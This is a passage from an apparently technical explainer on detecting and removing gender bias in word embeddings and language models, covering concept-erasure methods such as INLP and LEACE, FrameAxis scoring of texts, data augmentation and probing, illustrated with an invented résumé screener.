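Subtracting one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. The dot product of two word vectors is the sum of a gender part and a part from all the other dimensions. If both words have a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction *g*, the average for occupations in the Google News vectors, the gender part is 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. If both cosines are 0.3, it is still only 0.09. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

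The clustering figure probably overstates the amount of stereotyping. The most female words include "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male ones include "rookie" and "training camp". These words would cluster separately by subject even if nobody held stereotypes about women or sport. The difference between stereotype and subject matter is less important for hiring, because a classifier can use either. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour men from such cues without explicit information about gender.

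### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a vector of their own, so they define a direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used this to find gender directions that nobody would think to choose by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and subtracts each vector's projection on the classifier's direction. It then trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats until a new one can do no better than guess. (A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted total is zero.)

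On GloVe word vectors, removing ten learned directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender association to 54.4%. Removing ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs, such as woman–man, left it at 80.7%. Running 35 rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, and three WEAT tests with men's and women's names no longer gave significant results.

A small neural network trained on the same vectors still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, but a different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance. An auditor who tried only the second would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone. The words' neighbours also kept much of their old pattern, as the correlation between a profession's original gender association and the associations of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

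*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that blocking linear classifiers doesn't require repeated projection. Removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, worked about as well as INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding less, although INLP did better on WEAT.

The proof in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction is enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the same as its score for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, no set of weights can give them different average scores. Any remaining variation in the scores only adds error, so a linear classifier can do no better than give everyone the same answer. The paper also proves that if no linear classifier can beat a constant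 guess, the averages must be equal.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. The formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x-\bar{x})$$

Here *x̄* is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with gender, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from *x*. For two groups, LEACE removes one direction, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to run INLP on BERT vectors.

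### What the guarantee leaves open

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each vector is a single number, which is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a rule that labels everyone at 0 a man and everyone else a woman is always right. Even a linear classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 is right for 75% of people if the groups are the same size. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the losses that training normally minimises, such as logistic loss, but not accuracy.

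Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased attributes in practice. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to face-image embeddings from four models, then tried to recover the erased attributes. They scored each attempt by the chance that a random image with the attribute ranks above a random image without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new images, a linear classifier scored about 0.54 to 0.55 and a small neural network about 0.86 to 0.90.

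The linear score is slightly above 0.5 because the guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the erasure. A fully trained linear classifier always scores 0.5 on that data, so an auditor can't use it to check how well the erasure will work on new applicants.

Later retraining can also restore much of the bias. Researchers have tested both INLP and LEACE on online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues compiled. A classifier must identify each person's profession from 28 options. The gender gap for a profession is the difference between the share of its women and the share of its men whose profession the classifier identifies correctly. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps across professions for classifiers that use BERT vectors.

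| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, classifier retrained | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, original classifier | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier retrained | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Retraining the classifier after LEACE raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap. The new classifier probably used other features that correlate with gender within a profession. An employer that erased gender from its vectors and then trained a new model on its recruiters' past decisions would run the same risk. INLP kept the gap low despite retraining, but it reduced accuracy more. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession, which targets the differences that this gap measures.

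### When gender is related to the task

A method that equalises women and men overall can make them differ within a profession. Suppose 80% of an employer's male applicants and 20% of its female applicants are engineers, and the rest are nurses. A score for engineering background gives every engineer 1 and every nurse 0, so men average 0.8 and women 0.2. Linear erasure must make these averages equal. They become equal if the score stops distinguishing engineers from nurses or if, for example, every woman's score increases by 0.6. With that increase, anyone who knows an applicant's profession can work out their gender from the score, and a female nurse (0.6) is closer to a male engineer (1) than a male nurse (0) is.

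He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. When an attribute is related to the task, a linear method that equalises the groups overall must either lose the linear information about the task or leave a difference between people with the same task label.

Removing group information lowers a classifier's accuracy more when the group is closely related to the label being predicted. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with tweets in African American English and Standard American English by varying the share of positive tweets that came from each group. When each group wrote half of the positive tweets, INLP reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, although the gap between the groups also shrank from 0.45 to 0.15.

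Medicine gives clearer examples of legitimate gender associations. A program that reads clinical notes should connect ovarian cancer with women and prostate cancer with men. Hard debiasing kept that analogy because it exempts a list of gender-specific words, but some words are hard to classify. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "estrogen", a hormone that men also have in small amounts, and "nursing", which can mean a profession or breastfeeding. INLP and LEACE have no such list and alter every vector they receive.

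The best measurements of how much erasure harms medical predictions come from images, to which the same mathematics applies. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score for detecting the condition from 0.907 to 0.731. After erasure, the best attempts to detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis still scored 0.771, down from 0.870.

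Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences among people with the same task label. It brought the diagnosis score back to 0.865, while the score for detecting a tube among such patients stayed about the same, at 0.767. In hiring, it would remove gender differences only among equally qualified applicants, which is closer to what an employer should want. But it needs a trustworthy label for "equally qualified". If the label is the recruiters' past decisions, the method preserves the link between gender and those decisions, including any bias in them.

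In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) also use the example of CV screening, where erasing gender can remove evidence of an applicant's profession. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the group averages but keeps the vectors' covariance with the task label unchanged. They also proved that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone then retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because both methods remove the same direction. SPLICE can help when the classifier stays fixed or its training includes such a penalty.

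### Nonlinear erasure and context-dependent models

Recent methods try to block nonlinear classifiers too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, align the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages, which in some settings reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to nearly chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that earlier nonlinear methods protect only against certain kinds of classifier. Their method, Obliviator, changes the vectors in small steps, each reducing a general measure of statistical dependence on the attribute. They found that erasure did less damage to the vectors of more capable models, which separate gender from other information more cleanly.

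Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any remaining dependence on gender. On BERT vectors of the biographies, this reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession prediction was about 74% accurate. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's accuracy on professions was 56% to 61%. Unaltered BERT vectors gave about 80% in the earlier studies, so the new method probably lowers profession accuracy by around six points.

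The method also did better than Obliviator on three later models. With vectors from LLaMA-3.2-1B, it kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy, so part of its advantage in profession accuracy may come from weaker erasure. These models are small by current standards, and the tests cover vectors passed to a separate classifier. The invented screener writes its own summaries and recommendations, so erasing gender from it would mean editing the model as it runs.

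Simai and colleagues prove that their method would work perfectly under ideal conditions. One condition is that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of gender, which they admit is idealised and which clearly fails for professions. Even perfect nonlinear erasure can't fully separate the two, as He and colleagues proved. If gender and profession are related, vectors that reveal profession but, on their own, not gender must still reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the profession. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that too little of it can give a false sense of protection.

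Context-dependent models also make it harder to say which gender to erase. In a biography, the subject's gender may conflict with the stereotyped gender of a word such as "plumber". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and found a gender direction in its vectors. They tested sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The profession's vector often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun, and the model did far better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Erasure based on applicants' stated gender may therefore remove different information than erasure based on job-title stereotypes, so an auditor would need to test for both.

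## Scoring how texts describe people with framing axes

A framing axis directly measures the letters and summaries that people have already written or read, which don't change when someone erases gender from a model's vectors. On the incapable–capable axis, a text scores higher when more of its words lie towards the capable end. An auditor could use these scores to compare the invented screener's summaries of women and men.

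Kwak, An and colleagues (2020) introduced the main version of the method in *FrameAxis* to study framing, which means emphasising one aspect of an issue over others. For example, a newspaper can cover poverty through stories of people who succeeded by hard work or through failed national policies, and readers of the success stories become more likely to blame poor people for being poor. Using FrameAxis to look for discrimination extends the method beyond its original purpose, and the original evidence for the method comes from restaurant reviews and political headlines.

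### From single words to whole texts

FrameAxis grew out of a method for scoring single words. "Soft" is more negative in a discussion of sport than in one about toy animals, and a general dictionary of positive and negative words misses the difference. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, therefore trained word vectors on each community's own text and measured where a word falls between two opposite poles. They averaged the vectors of the words at each pole, subtracted one average from the other to get the axis, and took the cosine between the axis and the word:

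$$V_{\text{axis}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^{+}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j^{-},\qquad \text{score}(w)=\cos(v_w,V_{\text{axis}})$$

A framing axis is built like a group direction, but with opposite traits in place of groups. An and colleagues built 732 axes from antonyms in ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, keeping only pairs that most crowd workers agreed were opposites.

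They tested the method on sentiment because reliable lists of positive and negative English words exist. With ten hand-picked words at each pole, a random positive word outscored a random negative one 92.2% of the time, slightly more often than with three more complicated methods. With one word at each pole, the result depended heavily on which words they chose. "Good" and "bad" reached 92.4%, but "happy" and "evil" reached 67.2%, and the average over 100 such pairs was 78.2%. Expanding each pole with its ten nearest words raised the average only to 80.6%.

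FrameAxis comes from the same three researchers and a fourth colleague, Elise Jing. It goes back to using one word per pole, which makes it easy to produce many axes. But an auditor who cares about one trait should build its axis from several words, for the same reasons that apply to seed words in WEAT.

### The four steps of FrameAxis

The first step is to collect the axes. Kwak and colleagues took 1,828 pairs of opposite adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and dropped 207 that had no GloVe vectors, which left 1,621 axes. A researcher who already knows which traits matter can use only the axes for those traits.

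The second step scores every word in the text against each axis. A word's contribution to axis *f* is the cosine between its vector and the axis:

$$c_f^w=\cos(v_w,v_f),\qquad v_f=v_{w^+}-v_{w^-}$$

The third step combines the words. The text's bias on the axis is the average contribution of its words, where *n* is the number of times each word occurs and *N* is the total number of words:

$$\text{bias}_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} n_w\,c_f^w$$

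"Bias" here only means that the text leans towards one pole, which may be perfectly fair. A text can also use both poles heavily, as a letter does when it calls someone brilliant at research and hopeless at teaching. Its bias may then be near zero even though it talks about ability constantly. A second quantity, intensity, detects this by averaging the squared distance of each contribution from a baseline *b*, which is the bias of the whole collection of texts:

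$$\text{intensity}_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} n_w\,(c_f^w-b_f)^2$$

The fourth step checks whether chance could explain the result. Kwak and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from the whole collection, each as large as the text in question, and compute each sample's bias and intensity. The effect size is the text's value minus the samples' average. They treat an axis as significant if a two-tailed test gives a p-value below 0.05.

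### Two sets of reference letters

As an example with invented figures, suppose an auditor has two sets of reference letters, one for men and one for women, with ten words in each set. On an incapable–capable axis, "brilliant" contributes 0.5, "helpful" 0.1 and every other word 0.

| Word | Contribution | Count in men's letters | Count in women's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
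| helpful | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| all others | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The men's bias is (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.22, and the women's is (1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.10. Both sets lean towards "capable", the men's more than the women's. The baseline for all twenty words is 0.16.

For intensity, "brilliant" is 0.34 away from the baseline, "helpful" is 0.06 away and the other words are 0.16 away. The men's letters score (4 × 0.34² + 2 × 0.06² + 4 × 0.16²) / 10 = 0.0572, and the women's score (1 × 0.34² + 5 × 0.06² + 4 × 0.16²) / 10 = 0.0236. The men's letters have more than twice the intensity of the women's.

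Intensity, as defined, can also give irrelevant words more weight than relevant ones. In this calculation, a word unrelated to ability adds 0.0256 to the sum, seven times as much as "helpful", because its score of zero is further from the baseline than the 0.1 for "helpful". In ordinary text, most words have little to do with any given axis and the baseline is probably closer to zero, so the problem should be smaller. It could still matter for reference letters, where nearly everyone is praised. Bias is safer than intensity for comparing groups.

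Ten words per group are far too few to show that the gap of 0.12 between men and women isn't due to chance. Random samples of ten words from the pool would typically differ from 0.16 by about 0.06, as much as the men's letters do. With a hundred words per group in the same proportions, the typical difference would shrink to 0.02 and the result would be significant. Drawing single words at random also treats each word as independent evidence, though one referee may have written "brilliant" all four times. An auditor should therefore resample whole letters.

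Testing many axes also risks false alarms. If an auditor tested all 1,621 at the 0.05 level, about 81 would be significant on average even if the letters didn't differ by gender. Choosing a few axes in advance avoids most of these false alarms. A wide search is still useful for finding traits that nobody thought of, as long as the auditor confirms them on new letters.

### Restaurant reviews and headlines

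Kwak and colleagues first applied FrameAxis to restaurant reviews with known sentiment. The bad–good axis separated positive from negative reviews better than 99.9% of the other axes, while the irreligious–religious axis did better than only about 20% of them. For service, positive reviews leaned towards "hospitable" and negative ones towards "worst".

The researchers could also trace each result to particular words. "Delicious" made up 1.23% of the words in positive food reviews and 0.10% in the others, so it contributed a lot to the positive reviews' shift towards "savory". An auditor needs this kind of breakdown because a manager can check a list of words more easily than a difference of 0.12.

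Crowd workers then compared FrameAxis's ten top-ranked axes with ten random ones and chose the list that better described a set of texts, such as positive reviews of service. They picked FrameAxis's list 87.5% of the time when axes were ranked by bias and 75.0% when they were ranked by intensity, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Random axes are easy to beat, so this is good evidence that the top axes are relevant, but not that the scores rank individual texts correctly.

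The political test used 50,073 headlines from 572 liberal and conservative outlets. In headlines about immigration, conservative outlets leaned more towards "illegal" on the illegal–legal axis and used the axis more intensively. For abortion, the four most relevant axes showed no significant difference between the two sides. This could be reassuring, since the method doesn't find a partisan gap everywhere, or the method could be missing differences in how the sides write about abortion.

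The headline that leaned furthest towards "illegal" was "U.S. to Stop Deporting Some Illegal Immigrants". It reports a lenient policy, but the score reflects its vocabulary. The axis is more useful for comparing large groups of texts, where such mistakes may partly cancel out, than for judging one text.

### When the embedding tilts the score

FrameAxis takes its word vectors from an existing embedding, so they reflect associations in the text that the embedding was trained on. In GloVe, "immigrant" has a cosine similarity of 0.463 to "illegal" and 0.362 to "legal". An outlet will therefore score further towards "illegal" just by mentioning immigrants more often. Similarly, "food" is much closer to "savory" (0.43) than to "unsavory" (0.16), so Kwak and colleagues removed it from the restaurant reviews.

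They suggest a more general remedy, in which the researcher lists the words that shift the score most, replaces those they judge to reflect a stereotype with a placeholder, and repeats until none remain. The results depend on the researcher's judgement, but the process makes that judgement visible.

The danger is greater when the texts are about women and men, because the words that refer to each group may not be neutral on the axis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "he" contributes 0.05 towards "capable", "she" contributes −0.05, and a tenth of the words in each letter are pronouns. Two letters that are otherwise identical would then differ by 0.01, and the auditor would attribute to the referees a difference that came from GloVe. Replacing names, pronouns and gendered nouns in both sets before scoring prevents this.

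Names cause a similar problem when researchers measure racial bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues found that WEAT scores from social media posts predict anti-Black bias across American metropolitan areas, but only through how often the names occur.

*Anchoring race* (2026) tested different sets of names for building a race axis. Axes built from sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable than those built from other categories and correlated most strongly with human ratings. American names generalised less well. This is a drawback for hiring audits in the United States, because résumé screeners there mostly receive American names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan used American names in their experiment.

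### Axes built from words in context

GloVe's static vectors mix a word's different meanings and can place opposites close together, because people use opposites in similar sentences. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) points out that these problems undermine the SemAxis method of adding nearest neighbours to a pole. For example, on an axis from "green" to "experienced", the neighbours of "green" include "red" but not "inexperienced".

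They built their poles from WordNet synonyms and computed context-dependent vectors with BERT. To get clear examples of each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contained it, hid the adjective and used BERT to predict the missing word. They dropped sentences in which BERT gave the adjective's antonyms a higher probability than its synonyms. From the rest, they kept the 100 sentences in which the synonyms were most likely and averaged the adjective's vectors from those. They standardised the vectors so that no single dimension would dominate.

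To check an axis, Lucy and colleagues left out one adjective at a time and tested whether it fell on its own pole's side of the axis. They counted an axis as consistent if the left-out adjectives from each pole did so on average. BERT with random sentences gave 393 consistent axes, fewer than GloVe's 503. The full method, which also chooses and standardises the contexts, gave 512, so those steps mattered more than switching to a newer model. Three students ranked five methods by how well their top axes described occupations. The full method had an average rank of 1.97, where 1 is best, and GloVe had 3.49.

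Even with better axes, health occupations came out close to "unhealthy", presumably because doctors spend their days with ill people. Lucy and colleagues warn that closeness to an adjective can reflect any association and doesn't show that the person has the trait. By the same logic, a résumé from a fraud investigator could lean towards "dishonest", and one from a teacher of struggling pupils towards "incapable".

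Lucy and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of context by replacing every job title with "person". The results were harder to interpret than those for the job titles. The word "person" had such strong associations of its own that the same poles ranked highest for most occupations, until the researchers looked only at how each group of contexts differed from the average. For the invented screener, the equivalent would be to replace each name and pronoun with "the applicant" and compare that phrase's vectors in the two sets of summaries.

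### Warmth and competence in model output

Most work on how language models describe people uses two traits, warmth and competence, instead of hundreds. They come from the Stereotype Content Model, a theory in social psychology. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) summarises warmth as how well-intentioned someone seems and competence as how able they seem to act on their intentions. A description can be high in one and low in the other. Kelly's ChatGPT letter was warm, while Joseph's emphasised leadership. A sentiment score, which rates only how positive a text is, or a regard score, which rates how favourably it presents someone, could easily miss this difference.

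*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) found this pattern in six recent models. It measured how each model rated 34 regional identities on four traits for warmth and four for competence. In every model, regions that ranked higher on warmth tended to rank lower on competence. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but the GPT-5.4 correlation were significant. Averaging warmth and competence into one good–bad score would hide much of this trade-off.

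These are ratings, however, and a model may not write the way it answers a questionnaire. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, tested both in GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2. They asked 97 people and the three models how society views seven groups. The people, GPT and LLaMA all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence. The models then wrote descriptions and stories about members of each group. The scores for these texts matched the human survey less closely, although they ranked the groups in a similar order for competence. In the stories, women had the power to heal others, and a man who learned to climb became "stronger and more confident".

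Ostrow and Lopez took the traits of some words from an existing dictionary. They scored the rest by cosine similarity to a list of positive words for warmth or a list of positive words for competence. This is not a true framing axis, because it has no negative pole. Opposites often have similar vectors, so "incompetent" could score close to the competence list. SemAxis and FrameAxis subtract the vector of the opposite, which is meant to prevent this.

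*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applied FrameAxis to models' explanations of their moral judgements, using axes between moral opposites such as harm and care or betrayal and loyalty. Models from xAI used the language of care and fairness less than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This use is close to the original purpose of FrameAxis because it measures which values a text emphasises rather than how the text treats a group.

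*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Six models wrote 23,400 short texts, such as lesson plans and reports, in the role of Indian workers with an assigned gender, job and personality. The researchers put about 200 stereotypically male and 200 stereotypically female words into short sentences and averaged the sentence vectors for each gender. A sentence's score is its similarity to the male average minus its similarity to the female average. Texts written in the role of a manipulative, narcissistic or callous person tended to be more stereotyped.

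As a check, three people compared 100 pairs of texts. They judged the version with a personality to be more stereotyped than the plain version in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the general finding but doesn't directly test whether the score agrees with the human judgments on each pair.

Two features of the score would cause problems in a hiring audit. The male list includes "engineer" and the female list includes "caregiver", so a summary can score as male just because the applicant is an engineer. A whole text also gets the score of its most extreme sentence, so one sentence about caring for a parent could outweigh five about running a department.

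### Human ratings and overlapping axes

A score on a capable axis is useful only if it matches what people understand by "capable". The best test of this is in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), which compared the positions of 301 words on 28 axes with survey ratings of the same words. In the survey, 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, with about 24 ratings for each word and scale. The researchers built each axis from ten pairs of opposites, using the fixed vectors that a language model looks up before its first layer. The correlations between ratings and positions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the axes.

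*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the comparison for 360 words and 32 axes, using activations from the middle layers of two Llama models. The weakest correlations were just above 0.3, and the strongest were above 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means the axis accounts for 64% of the variation in people's ratings, and 0.3 means 9%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new axis works because others do, and should check it against human ratings first. These studies also used isolated words, which are easier to rate than a paragraph about an applicant.

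The axes also overlap. If the 32 axes were unrelated, any three would account for about 9% of their total variation, but the three main directions accounted for more than 45% in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. In both models, the most important direction was close to good versus bad. People's ratings overlap in a similar way, so most of this overlap is a property of meaning, not a defect in the models.

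The overlap between axes affects a model's answers. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers steered the model by moving a word's vector along one axis, then asked it about another. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. This spillover increased with the cosine between the two axes, and averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model.

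The overlap can make a gap look smaller in an audit because praise for warmth partly counts as competence. If the warmth and competence axes have a cosine of 0.3, a word that points exactly along the warmth axis scores 0.3 on competence, although it conveys nothing about ability. In the invented reference letters, which praise women's warmth, "helpful" contributes 0.1 towards "capable", perhaps only because it is a warm and positive word. Setting its contribution to 0 would lower the men's bias from 0.22 to 0.20 and the women's from 0.10 to 0.05, widening the gap from 0.12 to 0.15.

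Removing the overlap between axes can make them less accurate. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the embedding, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. People think of kind things as good, so some of the overlap belongs in the measurement. An auditor can report the competence gap both with and without the part that a good–bad axis explains. If the gap disappears without that part, the letters describe women less favorably in general, which may be unfair but is a different finding.

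### Negation and the person described

FrameAxis treats a text as a bag of words, counting the words and ignoring their order. It scored "There was no ambience" as closer to "beautiful" than to "ugly", because people use "ambience" about attractive places. Similarly, if a reference letter calls someone "never careless", the method counts "careless" but doesn't detect the praise.

Kwak and colleagues tried a possible fix on this one example, using a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. It gave "there was no ambience" a similarity of 0.62 to "ambience is ugly" and 0.32 to "ambience is beautiful", correctly placing it closer to the negative sentence. This improves accuracy but makes it harder to show which words produced a score. Plisiecki (2026) argues that developers mostly optimise embeddings for prediction and search, and that an embedding that works well for those purposes may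 be a poor scientific instrument if nobody can trace its measurements back to the text.

Word counts also ignore whom a description is about. If an assistant's recommendation letter says "She assisted a brilliant director", they count "brilliant" as describing the assistant. If women more often appear in supporting roles, letters about them will contain more praise for other people, and the method will underestimate the difference in how writers describe women and men.

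*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) presents a dataset built to address both problems. Each of its 1,633 items pairs a social media post with a person or group, because one post can praise Donald Trump and attack Barack Obama. Four to seven people rated each pair from −3 to 3 on competence and on the two parts of warmth, trust and sociability. One post asks believers to leave because the meeting will "continue for the grown ups only". The raters gave religious people the lowest possible competence score for this post, although none of the quoted words means "incompetent".

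Language models were mediocre at the same task. For competence, GPT-4o matched the average human rating, rounded to a whole number, 34% of the time and came within one point 80% of the time. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, scored 28% and 73% without examples. A much smaller model trained on the dataset did slightly better than both, at 36% and 86%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the raters' own disagreement limits how well any model can match them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the raters' agreement was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and only 0.30 for competence. Competence is the trait that matters most in hiring, so an auditor should have several people read a sample of summaries and should report how much they disagree.

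### Correcting the training text

If scores on an axis show that the training text describes women as less capable, the developer can change the text before training. The simplest option is to remove the documents with the most lopsided scores. This relies on the scores of single documents, which negation and misplaced credit distort the most. It could also remove many of the documents about women, leaving the model with less to learn from.

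Reweighting keeps every document but makes some count more than others. Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each document with the gender swapped, so that "she led the audit" also appears as "he led the audit". The swap has to cover names, pronouns and nouns, and it can produce nonsense, such as a man who took leave to give birth. In languages such as Spanish, articles and adjectives must change too. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to make the swaps fit their context.

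An example with the invented employer shows how the two methods differ. Suppose its training data contain 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified, and its recruiters advanced 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Half of the women and none of the men listed softball on their résumés. The recruiters ignored softball, so they advanced 40% of the women who listed it and 40% of those who didn't.

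After augmentation, every résumé appears once as a man's and once as a woman's, with the same decision. For reweighting, each group should have 50 advanced and 50 rejected applicants, so an advanced man counts as 50/60, or 0.83, and an advanced woman as 50/40, or 1.25. Rejected men count as 1.25 and rejected women as 0.83. The table gives the share of applicants advanced in each version of the data. (All figures are invented.)

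| Training data | Men | Women | Softball on résumé | No softball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| With gender-swapped copies | 50% | 50% | 40% | 53% |
| Reweighted | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Augmentation removes the link between gender and the decision but not the link between softball and the decision. A model trained on the augmented data would treat a matched pair with different names alike, and so pass that test. It could still mark down softball players, who are all women among the real applicants. Retraining brought back much of the gender gap in the LEACE biography experiments, probably for the same reason.

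Reweighting removes both links here, but only because the example assumes equally qualified groups. If the men in the data had more relevant experience, equalising the rates would teach the model to undervalue experience. Augmentation doesn't have this drawback, because a résumé and its swapped copy list the same experience. It is the better choice for a developer who trusts the recruiters' judgement of everything except gender. If the developer suspects that the recruiters also penalised women's hobbies, colleges or career breaks, those penalties need to be dealt with directly.

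The employer can't be sure from the table or the weights how the retrained model will behave, because the screener learned most of its language from text the employer never saw. After retraining, the employer should run matched pairs again, including pairs that differ in whether they mention softball as well as in names, and score the new summaries on the same axes as the old ones.

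## Finding group information inside a trained model

Suppose the invented résumé screener advances women and men equally often in matched pairs. The model may not encode gender, or it may encode gender without using it in this decision, in which case gender could affect the result under a new prompt or for a different job. Outputs alone can't distinguish these cases. With access to the model's weights, someone can use tools that support increasingly strong claims: that a word in the résumé affected the recommendation, that the activations contain information about gender, and that this information changes the recommendation.

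A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons transform each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its results to the vectors instead of replacing them. The last token's vector therefore accumulates the information used to choose the next word, such as "advance" or "reject".

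### Which words mattered

Input attribution gives each word in an input a number for its contribution to one output score. The simplest method deletes a word and runs the model again. Saliency methods instead calculate how fast the score would change if the word's vector changed slightly, which is quicker for a long text.

Suppose a woman's résumé reveals her gender twice, through her first name and through a line about captaining a women's softball team. The table gives the probability that the screener advances her. (The figures are invented.)

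| Version of the résumé | Probability of "advance" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60% |
| Without the name | 61% |
| Without the softball line | 61% |
| Without either | 70% |

Attribution methods score individual words, but a résumé can reveal gender through several of them. If an applicant's name and the word "softball" together lower her score by ten points, deleting only one can make it look unimportant, because the other still reveals her gender. An auditor who saw a low attribution score for the name would then be wrong to conclude that gender played no part. A high attribution score for "softball" would be just as hard to interpret, since the model might lower scores for women's sports or for hobbies in general.

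Attention weights record how strongly each token draws on the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recounts a long dispute over whether these weights can explain a model's behaviour. A head that attends to "Emily" might pass on her gender or the fact that the word is a name, and the weight doesn't show which.

### What a probe can show

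A probe is trained to predict the right answer for each input from the activations of one layer. An auditor could collect the last token's activations for 2,000 résumés, train a linear classifier to predict gender from 1,500 of them, and measure its accuracy on the other 500. The classifiers researchers used to check whether erasure had worked were also probes.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model contains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a standard review, quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features that the network doesn't use. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that follows from the input. For example, a résumé contains the applicant's name, so a large probe could learn to work out gender by itself.

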